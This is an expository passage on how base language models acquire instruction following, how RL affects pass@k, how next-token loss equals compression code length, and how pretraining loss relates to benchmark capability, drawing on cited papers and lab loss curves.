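In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how far the finetuning itself can be cut down. They started from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an early Ai2 model with no instruction data intentionally included in its pretraining. They finetuned each model in the ordinary way, on 1,030 instructions with responses, and then tried methods that leave out something apparently essential. An AI judge compared the outputs with those of the ordinarily tuned model, correcting for length. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

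| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Finetuning on responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Finetuning on school mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Finetuning on poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Finetuning on short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Finetuning on recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Finetuning on chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
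| Three hand-written rules, no finetuning | 24.4% | – |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7 percent for the poetry-tuned Llama-2, but its table of results assigns that figure to mathematics.)

Hewitt and colleagues finetuned models on responses alone, leaving the instruction blank in every example, so the training data did not pair requests with replies. They suspected that the base model already linked the two, and tested this. Given an instruction, the Llama-2 base model assigned the proper response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the tuned model. The base model could already match replies to requests, but it gave replies of any kind a lower probability than other continuations. Some responses restate the instruction, which might have revealed the link during finetuning, but removing most of the restatements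 left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged.

Models finetuned on a single task, such as writing poems, mostly still answered other requests in an ordinary way. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model opened with a hyphen, as its recipes did, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. Models tuned on mathematics tended to end their answers with four hash marks and a number, the format of the training solutions. Only the chess-tuned model kept entirely to its training format, and it answered the question about the states with a chess game. The chess data pair two players' ratings with a list of moves. All the other datasets pair a request in words with a fitting response, so the other models may have learned from them to respond to requests.

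The hand-written rules contain no examples at all. At each step, the adapted model multiplies the base model's probability for a token $w$ by a probability from the rules:

$$p_a(w\mid x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x).$$

One rule makes the end-of-text token gradually more likely as the response grows. Another changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. The third penalises tokens that have already appeared. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10 and 16 percent. The rules contain no information about kickball or geography, so whatever the model wrote on those subjects came from pretraining. Even with all three rules, the model lost three-quarters of the comparisons, and the researchers considered only one of their three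 sample outputs a really good answer.

### Does post-training only select what is already there?

Results like these support what Zhou and colleagues, in their 2023 paper *LIMA*, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. As Lin and colleagues recount, they finetuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and got a capable assistant. They proposed that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning teaches it which format to use with people. The argument needs three premises:

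1. Pretraining has already given the model the knowledge and skills that good responses require.
2. The model already connects requests with fitting responses.
3. It lacks only a high enough probability for responses of that kind, and post-training supplies it.

The second premise has the best support, from the ranking test and from the prompts that contained only answers. For the third, Lin and colleagues took responses from Llama-2's chat version and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7 percent of the time, and its top three included that token 92.2 percent of the time. Many of the differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were larger near the start of a response.

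These percentages don't show that the base model would have produced the same responses by itself, because at every position it was given the chat model's preceding text. The few tokens on which the models disagree can also matter a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, yet knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

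The first premise is the weakest, at least as a claim about every ability. Most of these tests cover advice, explanations and general knowledge, which are abundant in web text. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and acting as an agent may still need finetuning. Finetuning can also change which questions a model answers correctly, sometimes for the worse. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the finetuned version answered that it hadn't. Even if 1,000 examples are enough to make a decent assistant, a million might add something.

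### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the hypothesis, because it rewards right answers instead of a style of reply. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it, too, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce. Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, give the standard way to estimate it from $m$ sampled responses, $c$ of them correct:

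$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If 2 of 10 responses are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Averaging over problems can reverse the order of two models, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Chance per attempt, easy problem | Chance per attempt, hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
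| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in real models. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On this view, reinforcement learning makes some good solutions more likely but loses others.

One objection is that a model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. A model that picked at random from 100 possible answers would have a pass@1 of 0.01 but a pass@256 of 0.92. Wen and colleagues raised this objection later in 2025 and proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about base models in general. They describe a known mechanism that finds the names in a passage, suppresses any that have appeared twice and outputs the remaining one. A similar mechanism could complete "All A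 are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C" without using logic. Pass@k could also understate a base model's ability, because its output may not be an attempt to answer at all.

Another reply is that the early training runs were too short. Researchers at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that, after much longer reinforcement learning, a model solved problems on which its base model failed however many attempts they gave it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned parts of the solutions from easier problems. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model samples, so a solution with a chance of one in 10,000 will rarely get any reward. But if the solution combines two steps, each of which the model gets right one time in 100, training on problems that need only one of the steps can raise each to one in two. The combination then succeeds one time in four.

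The network's final step gives every token a probability above zero, so with untruncated sampling any solution that fits within the length limit would eventually appear, and pass@k would approach 1 for every model. Neither side can therefore mean "already present" literally, and they disagree about how many attempts should count. Raising a solution's chance from one in 10,000 to one in four is practically a new ability for someone who needs one good answer, but it may not be for someone asking where the underlying skills came from. The Olmo 3 results described earlier fit both views, since reinforcement learning greatly raised single-attempt accuracy on problems that the base model could nearly always solve within 16 attempts.

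The base model's probabilities also affect how well reinforcement learning works. Wu and colleagues pretrained models with altered versions of the next-token loss, some spreading probability over more tokens and others concentrating it. At both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the model that concentrated its probability was better at mathematics after reinforcement learning, even though the more varied models might be expected to do better by trying more approaches.

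## Prediction and compression as the same task

Prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning all start from a model pretrained to minimize its average loss on the next token. This loss also measures how well the model compresses text, because it gives the size per token of the smallest file from which a program with the same model could restore the text exactly. We can therefore work out, without looking inside the network, which texts a base model must assign high probability to.

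### Why probable symbols get short codes

The idea comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories. Shannon treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages. The messages' probabilities determine how briefly an engineer can encode them, and their meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Telegraph codes already relied on probability, giving E, the most common English letter, a single dot and Q, X and Z longer codes.

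Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a string of 0s and 1s, a codeword, for each symbol. The receiver can tell where each codeword ends as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. This limits the supply of short ones. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can begin with 0, so half of all possible strings are gone. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up $2^{-\ell}$. The shares can't add up to more than 1:

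$$\sum_s 2^{-\ell_s}\le 1.$$

Messages are shortest on average when each symbol's share of the supply equals its probability. Setting $2^{-\ell}=p$ gives

$$\ell=-\log_2 p.$$

Three symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. The average length is 1.5 bits per symbol, compared with 2 bits for codewords of equal length. Shannon called the lowest possible average, $H=-\sum_s p_s\log_2 p_s$, the entropy of the source.

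A symbol with a probability of 0.3 should ideally take 1.74 bits, but a codeword must be a whole number of bits long. Shannon avoided most of the rounding by encoding a long message as a single unit. He listed all possible messages from most to least probable, added up the probabilities of those above the one being sent, and wrote the total as a binary number. A message with probability $p$ needs fewer than $-\log_2 p+1$ digits, so rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message. The method is impractical because the list of possible messages is too long to write out for messages of any useful length.

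### Encoding a three-word message

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, needs only the probability of each symbol given the symbols before it, not the list. A language model outputs these probabilities.

Suppose a weather station sends one word a day, "fog", "rain" or "sun", and the message to encode is "rain, rain, sun". The sender and receiver share a model, whose probabilities are invented for this example. On the first day, fog has a probability of 0.2, rain 0.3 and sun 0.5. On a day after rain, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the three words in alphabetical order according to their probabilities, and keeps the piece for the word that occurred. The sender then divides that piece in the same way for the next word, using that day's probabilities.

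| Word | Piece for fog | Piece for rain | Piece for sun | Width of the piece kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0 to 0.2 | **0.2 to 0.5** | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 |
| rain | 0.2 to 0.23 | **0.23 to 0.41** | 0.41 to 0.5 | 0.18 |
| sun | 0.23 to 0.248 | 0.248 to 0.356 | **0.356 to 0.41** | 0.054 |

The final piece has width 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3, which is the probability of the message. The sender needs a string of bits that identifies a range inside this piece. Each bit halves the current range, with 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper. The string 0 stands for the range from 0 to 0.5, 01 for 0.25 to 0.5, 011 for 0.375 to 0.5, 0110 for 0.375 to 0.4375, and 01100 for 0.375 to 0.40625. That last range lies between 0.356 and 0.41, so the sender transmits 01100.

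The receiver reads 01100 as 0.375 and uses the same model to divide the interval. The number falls in the piece for rain, then rain again, then sun.

The message took five bits, and $-\log_2 0.054$ is 4.2. A range at least a quarter as wide as the final piece always fits inside it, so the code exceeds $-\log_2$ of the message's probability by at most 2 bits, however long the message is. Shannon's method has a slightly tighter limit, but it sorts the messages by probability. Arithmetic coding keeps them in alphabetical order, which matters for the reverse conversion, from a compressor to a predictor.

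In 1951, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* described a way to compress text using a person as the predictor. The person guessed a passage one letter at a time and was told the right letter after each wrong guess. They guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, with most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Replacing each correctly guessed letter with a dash loses no information, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could restore the passage. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter from similar experiments in which the guesser could see about 100 earlier letters.

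### The training loss is a code length

For a text of $T$ tokens, the width of the final piece is the product of the next-token probabilities. If $L$ is the loss in natural logarithms, the text therefore costs

$$-\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})=\frac{T\,L}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

plus at most 2. Dividing by $\ln 2$ only changes the unit. The sentence "The kettle is boiling." had a loss of 2.30 over five tokens, so it needs 16.6 bits before rounding and 18 at most. Stored in the usual way, at 8 bits for each of its 22 characters, it takes 176.

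Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*, give the corresponding result for averages. If texts come from a source $D$ and the model's distribution is $M$, then

$$H(D)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,M)\;\le\;\text{expected code length}\;\le\;H(D)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,M)+2.$$

The two terms add up to the expected loss on the whole text. Training cannot reduce the first term, the entropy $H(D)$. The second term is the number of extra bits caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Minimising the loss therefore also minimises the expected size of the compressed text, to within 2 bits per text.

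In practice, arithmetic coding adds very little overhead. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) compressed a million tokens of Wikipedia text with LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's early language models. The model's loss was 0.709 bits per character, and the compressed text took 0.7101. On the first tenth of the text, rounding every token up to a whole number of bits took 0.82 bits per character, compared with 0.69 for arithmetic coding.

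LLaMA's training data probably included these Wikipedia articles, so Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it on a book that Project Gutenberg released later. With LLaMA, the book took 0.84 bits per character, within Shannon's range, compared with 2.8 for zlib, an ordinary compression program.

### A text model that compresses pictures and sound

In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested the method on text and on images and speech, which language models are not built for. They used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on web text, books and code. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces. They then converted the image and speech data into text characters and counted any bits lost in the conversion.

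According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for the image format PNG. It compressed speech from LibriSpeech audiobooks to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the audio format FLAC. The paper's results table gives somewhat higher figures for Chinchilla, but they are still lower than those for PNG and FLAC. For the ordinary compression programs, the table below shows the better result from compressing either whole files or 2,048-byte pieces.

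| Compressed size as a share of the original | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 68.6% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for speech | – | 58.5% | 30.3% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla 70B, counting its weights | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

Chinchilla adapted to images and audio through in-context learning, and its compression improved as it processed more of each piece. Small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia did not adapt this way. They turned image patches into files about twice the original size, because confident wrong predictions take more bits to correct than storing the data without predictions. No method shrank random data. No lossless program can shorten every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

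The last row of the table adds the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights fill 140 gigabytes, so the compressed gigabyte with weights included is 140 times as large as the original. If the rate of 8.3 percent held for any amount of text, Chinchilla would need to compress about 150 gigabytes before its weights and the compressed text together took less space than the original text, and about 950 gigabytes before they took less space than LZMA2's output. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters beat LZMA2 on the same gigabyte, at 17.7 percent with its weights included, although it was trained on the first tenth of that gigabyte.

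### Three ways to count the model

Whether the weights should count toward the compressed size depends on what the receiver already has. Suppose a network with 10 million 16-bit parameters is trained on a corpus of 4 million tokens. Its loss on each successive million tokens during training is 17.6, 8, 5 and 4 bits per token, and once trained, its loss on the whole corpus is 3.5 bits per token. These numbers are invented, except for 17.6 bits, which is the loss on a token when all 200,019 entries in Microsoft AI's vocabulary are equally likely.

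| Method | What the sender transmits | Millions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with a finished model | The text; the receiver already has the weights | 14.0 |
| Two-part code | The weights, then the text | 174.0 |
| Coding while learning | The text, encoded with a network that improves along the way | 34.6 |

Delétang and colleagues' main comparison with PNG and FLAC uses the first method. The second is the basis of the minimum description length principle, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces to Jorma Rissanen in 1978. The principle is to choose the model $M$ for which the description of the model and the description of the data $D$ are shortest in total:

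$$L(M)+L(D\mid M).$$

A complicated model improves compression only if it saves more bits on the data than its own description takes up. One difficulty is that the same model can have a short description in one notation and a very long one in another, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out.

Coding while learning, also known as prequential coding, avoids this problem. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training program. The sender encodes the first block of text with the untrained network, and both sides train on that block. The sender then encodes the second block with the improved network, and so on. By the end the receiver has both the text and the trained weights, though the sender never transmitted the weights.

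Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how much the choice of code matters. They encoded the 50,000 labels of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for a receiver who already had the photographs. The labels took 166,000 bits with no model and more than 428 million with a two-part code that used 32 bits per weight. Coding while learning took 45,300 bits, and the network reached 93.3 percent accuracy on new photographs. They also tested a network on handwritten digits with random labels. A network can memorise such labels, but the code was no shorter than with no model once it included the information in the weights.

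In the invented example, coding while learning takes 20.6 million bits more than coding with the finished model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this difference, the area between the loss curve and its final level, to estimate the description length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected value of this difference is an upper limit on one such description length if the network ends up fitting its training labels almost perfectly. Language models don't meet that condition, because some of their loss always remains.

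"Pretraining is compression" is true in two senses. A finished model's loss on a text is the length of a code for that text, given a receiver who already has the model. Training also closely follows the procedure for coding while learning, because the program calculates the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it. The sum of those losses over a run is the length of a code for everything the model read, and the receiver needs only the training program to decode it. Ordinary pretraining does not apply the minimum description length principle, since the loss has no term for the size of the model, but with so much text this term would be small anyway. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up 64 gigabytes, about 0.3 percent of the 22 terabytes that its 5.5 trillion training tokens would fill at four bytes each.

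### Why gzip writes gibberish

The conversion can also run from compressor to predictor. Delétang and colleagues compressed a text $x$, then compressed it again with each possible next byte $b$ added, and gave a higher probability to bytes that made the file grow less:

$$p(b\mid x)\propto 2^{\,\ell(x)-\ell(xb)},$$

where $\ell$ is the compressed length in bits. They gave this gzip-based predictor almost 2,000 characters of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, ending in the middle of a sentence about hereditary peers with life peerages. It continued with strings such as "(0k5Ezatme,isbebmvcsouL". Chinchilla finished the sentence with a plausible clause about which title such a peer would use.

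One cause is that gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The saving appears only once a whole string has matched, but the method looks just one byte ahead, so it misses a continuation that would compress well after ten more letters.

Another cause is rounding. Compressed files have whole-number lengths, so the odds between any two next symbols must be a power of two. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces 0 with a probability of 0.6 and 1 with a probability of 0.4. The closest available probabilities are two-thirds and one-third, which add 0.014 bits per symbol, or 140 bits over 10,000 symbols. Arithmetic coding avoids this buildup by rounding only once per message.

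Better conversion would help only to a limited extent, because gzip is also a weak compressor. It compresses Wikipedia to 32.3 percent of its original size, or about 2.6 bits per character, compared with 0.7 for Chinchilla. Shannon calculated a similar figure, 2.62 bits per letter, for English using only the frequencies of single words. Text sampled from those frequencies has real words but no grammar. Even Shannon's sample with realistic word pairs, which begins "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer", does not form a coherent sentence.

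### Predictors and order-preserving compressors

Mazor and colleagues asked whether any good compressor can become an equally good predictor without these losses. They proved in October 2026 that it can if the compressor preserves order, and that without this condition the answer depends on an open question in cryptography.

A compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, if sorting the compressed files alphabetically puts the original texts in alphabetical order too. Call a predictor $\delta$-optimal if its expected loss on a complete text is at most $\delta$ bits above the entropy of the source, and a compressor $\delta$-optimal if its expected file length is. The theorem has two halves:

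1. From any $\delta$-optimal predictor, one can build a monotone compressor that is $(\delta+2)$-optimal.
2. From any $\delta$-optimal monotone compressor, one can build a $\delta$-optimal predictor.

Both constructions are efficient, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text.

Arithmetic coding, the first construction, preserves order because it lays out the pieces of the interval alphabetically. To find where a text's piece begins, the program adds up the probabilities of all the texts that come before it, working one position at a time so that it doesn't have to list them. "Rain, rain, sun" comes after everything that starts with fog (0.2), everything that starts with rain and then fog (0.03), and everything that starts with rain twice and then fog or rain (0.126), so its piece begins at 0.356.

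The second construction turns a compressor into a predictor by decompressing random bits. A program flips a coin until the results form a valid compressed file, then decompresses it. If a text $x$ compresses to $\ell(x)$ bits, the flips match its file with probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$. Some sequences of flips match no file, and the program assigns those to a neighbouring text, which can only raise that text's probability. So $x$ has a probability of at least $2^{-\ell(x)}$, and its loss is at most $\ell(x)$ bits. The predictor's average loss is therefore no greater than the compressor's average compressed length.

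This yields whole texts, but a predictor has to give the probability of the next token. All texts that begin with "The kettle" are next to each other in alphabetical order. Because the compressor preserves order, the coin-flip sequences that decompress to those texts also form one block. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds the two ends of the block, and the block's share of all sequences is the probability of the opening. Suppose there are eight flips, which give 256 possible sequences. Sequences 64 to 127 decompress to texts beginning "The kettle", and sequences 80 to 111 decompress to texts beginning "The kettle is". The blocks contain 64 and 32 sequences, so "is" has a probability of one half after "The kettle". With 1,000 flips, each search takes about 1,000 steps, while counting the sequences one by one would take $2^{1000}$.

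If the compressor scrambles the order, the relevant sequences may lie anywhere, and the binary search fails. Mazor and colleagues show that this can be a real obstacle by using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one.

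Suppose each text consists of a generator's $2n$-bit output followed by its $n$-bit seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the receiver can run the generator again to recover the output. This takes $n$ bits, exactly the entropy. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to predict the output before it sees the seed. Any efficient predictor's loss is close to $2n$ bits or more when $n$ is large, because one that did clearly better could be used to distinguish the output from random bits, which contradicts the definition of the generator. The excess of about $n$ bits grows in proportion to the length of the text, so no fixed allowance like the 2 bits in the first half of the theorem could bound it.

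This example is hard because of the order of the text. If the seed came first, an efficient predictor could run the generator and predict everything after it. Real documents can contain similar pairs, such as a long checksum followed by the short phrase that produced it.

Mazor and colleagues also proved a converse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, any efficient compressor for an efficiently sampled source can be converted into a predictor that is almost as good. They suggest that the need for order explains why programs such as gzip make poor text generators. That may be part of the reason, but the theorem doesn't show how much gzip loses this way, and gzip's weak compression would limit the text it generates even if the conversion were perfect.

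### Short codes for whatever occurs

Sampling from a base model is the same as feeding random bits to an arithmetic decoder. The prompt narrows the interval, and the random bits choose a point inside what is left. In the weather example, the prompt "rain" leaves the range from 0.2 to 0.5, and a random point in that range falls in the piece for a second "rain" 60 percent of the time. Continuations with short codes have wide pieces, so they come up often.

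The length of a continuation's code should depend only on how often the continuation occurs in the corpus. In the earlier example with the question about hens, an answer came next about 34 percent of the time. A model that assigns an answer that probability needs 0.93 bits on average to encode whether one follows. A more helpful model that gave an answer a probability of 0.98 would need 0.03 bits when an answer followed and 5.64 bits when one didn't. It would average 3.73 bits each time the question appeared, 2.8 more than the first model.

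The code must also cover errors. If 5 percent of writers spell "separate" as "seperate", the best code uses 4.3 bits for the misspelling and 0.07 for the correct form. A model that gave the misspelling a probability of zero could not encode pages that contain it. Factual errors need a nonzero probability for the same reason.

The compression account is less informative about prompts unlike anything in the corpus. Text that never occurs there does not affect the average loss, so two models with the same loss could continue an unfamiliar prompt in very different ways. Their continuations depend on how each network generalises, which the code length does not determine.

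The objective is also compatible with answering. If a good answer followed every question in the corpus, a model would need to answer every question to achieve the shortest code. The Qwen2.5 base models always tried to answer bare questions, so their training data may be close to this case.

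## Whether a lower prediction error means a more capable model

The many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus, argues OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Someone who agrees with this could mean any of the following:

- Compression is what intelligence consists of.
- Models with a lower loss tend to do better at other tasks.
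- Lowering a model's loss makes it more capable.

These claims need different evidence. Lower loss and greater ability could be correlated without one causing the other, just as height and reading skill are correlated in children because both increase with age.

### Compression as a theory of intelligence

The idea that compression is intelligence goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general method of prediction in 1964. His method uses every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. It predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the programs that output each possible symbol next. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight, so after 01010101, the very short program that prints 01 forever dominates the prediction.

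Suppose a program of $K$ bits can compute the true probabilities $\mu$ of whatever source produced the data. Solomonoff's predictor $M$ then satisfies, up to a small constant,

$$-\log_2 M(x)\le -\log_2\mu(x)+K.$$

The method needs at most about $K$ bits more than a predictor that knew the source from the start, no matter how long the data is. No program can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever.

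The computer scientist Marcus Hutter joined this predictor to a planner that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2007 he and Shane Legg defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that environment. Simple environments count for most, but an agent needs to do well in many.

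This definition rewards success at goals. Compression helps Hutter's ideal agent work out which environment it is in, but the agent also needs a planner to choose its actions. The ideal agent also has unlimited computing time. When time is limited, text that compresses well can still be hard to predict, as in the earlier example of pseudorandom text followed by its seed. The theory gives good reason to think that an agent with goals benefits from accurate predictions, but it can't show whether real networks that compress better are also more capable.

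### Loss and benchmark scores across 31 models

The main early test came from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They took 31 public base models from several companies and measured how well each compressed three collections of recent text, chosen to match the abilities that 12 benchmarks test:

| Ability | Text to compress | Number of benchmarks |
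|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | 5 |
| Coding | 98 million characters of GitHub code, mainly Python | 3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | 4 |

All the text dated from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. Models that specialise in code or mathematics were compared only on their own subject.

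Huang and colleagues measured the loss in bits per character, because the loss per token depends on how a model splits the text into tokens. The loss on the earlier sentence "The kettle is boiling." averaged 2.30 per token over five tokens. If another model gave the whole sentence the same probability but split it into eight tokens, its loss per token would be 1.44 and its perplexity would be 4.2 instead of 10, although its predictions would be no better. For both models, the total loss is 16.6 bits over 22 characters, or 0.75 bits per character.

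In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. It is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. A straight line therefore accounts for roughly 90 percent of the variation in average scores, a strong fit for models that differ in size, design and training data.

Huang and colleagues overstate the relationship when they call it "a universal principle". They tested only well-trained models, and many of the 31 are different sizes of the same model family, so there are fewer than 31 independent cases. They left out post-trained models because those no longer predict arbitrary text well. Benchmark scores can also rise for narrow reasons. In one case they cite, adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice tests by more than 10 points but left TriviaQA scores unchanged.

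### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence covers much stronger models but comes from a single company. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with them:

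| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 0.47 | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 | Unknown |

The third column is $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens. These probabilities multiply over a text, so a small increase per token has a large effect on a long text. For a file of 1,000 tokens, an increase from 0.40 to 0.47, which corresponds to lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, makes the file $e^{150}$ (about $10^{65}$) times as probable. Small average gains can thus matter a lot for long pieces of work, provided they fall on tokens that affect the result.

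Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had seen what the models could do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A smooth loss curve can forecast the next loss well without being much help in predicting what a model with that loss will be able to do.

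The curve also has long stretches in which loss and ability did not change together. Mowshowitz points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little. But GPT-5.2 scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0. On the same scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

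Progress on the index accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely falling. The loss has since started to fall faster too. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluator METR. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

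Two capability indices showed no matching break in trend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR researchers offered in December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, a skill that the indices reflect but the loss does not. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

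### Equal losses and unequal scores

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, replied with its own loss curve. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also gives pairs of models with nearly the same loss and very different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the figures for GPT-4o and o1, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) has the rest. The last column gives the public scores from Epoch AI, which are close to Anthropic's:

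| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | about equal | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | about equal | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about equal | 140 | 141.6 |

"About equal" describes the three Claude models relative to each other. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so its loss values can't be compared with OpenAI's.

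o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer, a behavior that OpenAI strengthened with reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to this reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 shows even more clearly that pretraining loss does not determine what a finished model can do, because its loss is lower than o3's but it scores 12 points less. OpenAI agrees, since Pachocki's post says that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce the loss.

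The same figures fit the correlation between lower loss and higher capability better if we leave out the models that reason at length. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 have losses of 0.99, 0.91, 0.904 and 0.876, and their scores on Epoch's index rise as loss falls, from 118.6 to 125.8, about 128 and 137.2. But this is only four models, and OpenAI's post-training methods also improved over those years. Epoch's margins of error for the older models are also wide, with GPT-4's running from 115 to 133.

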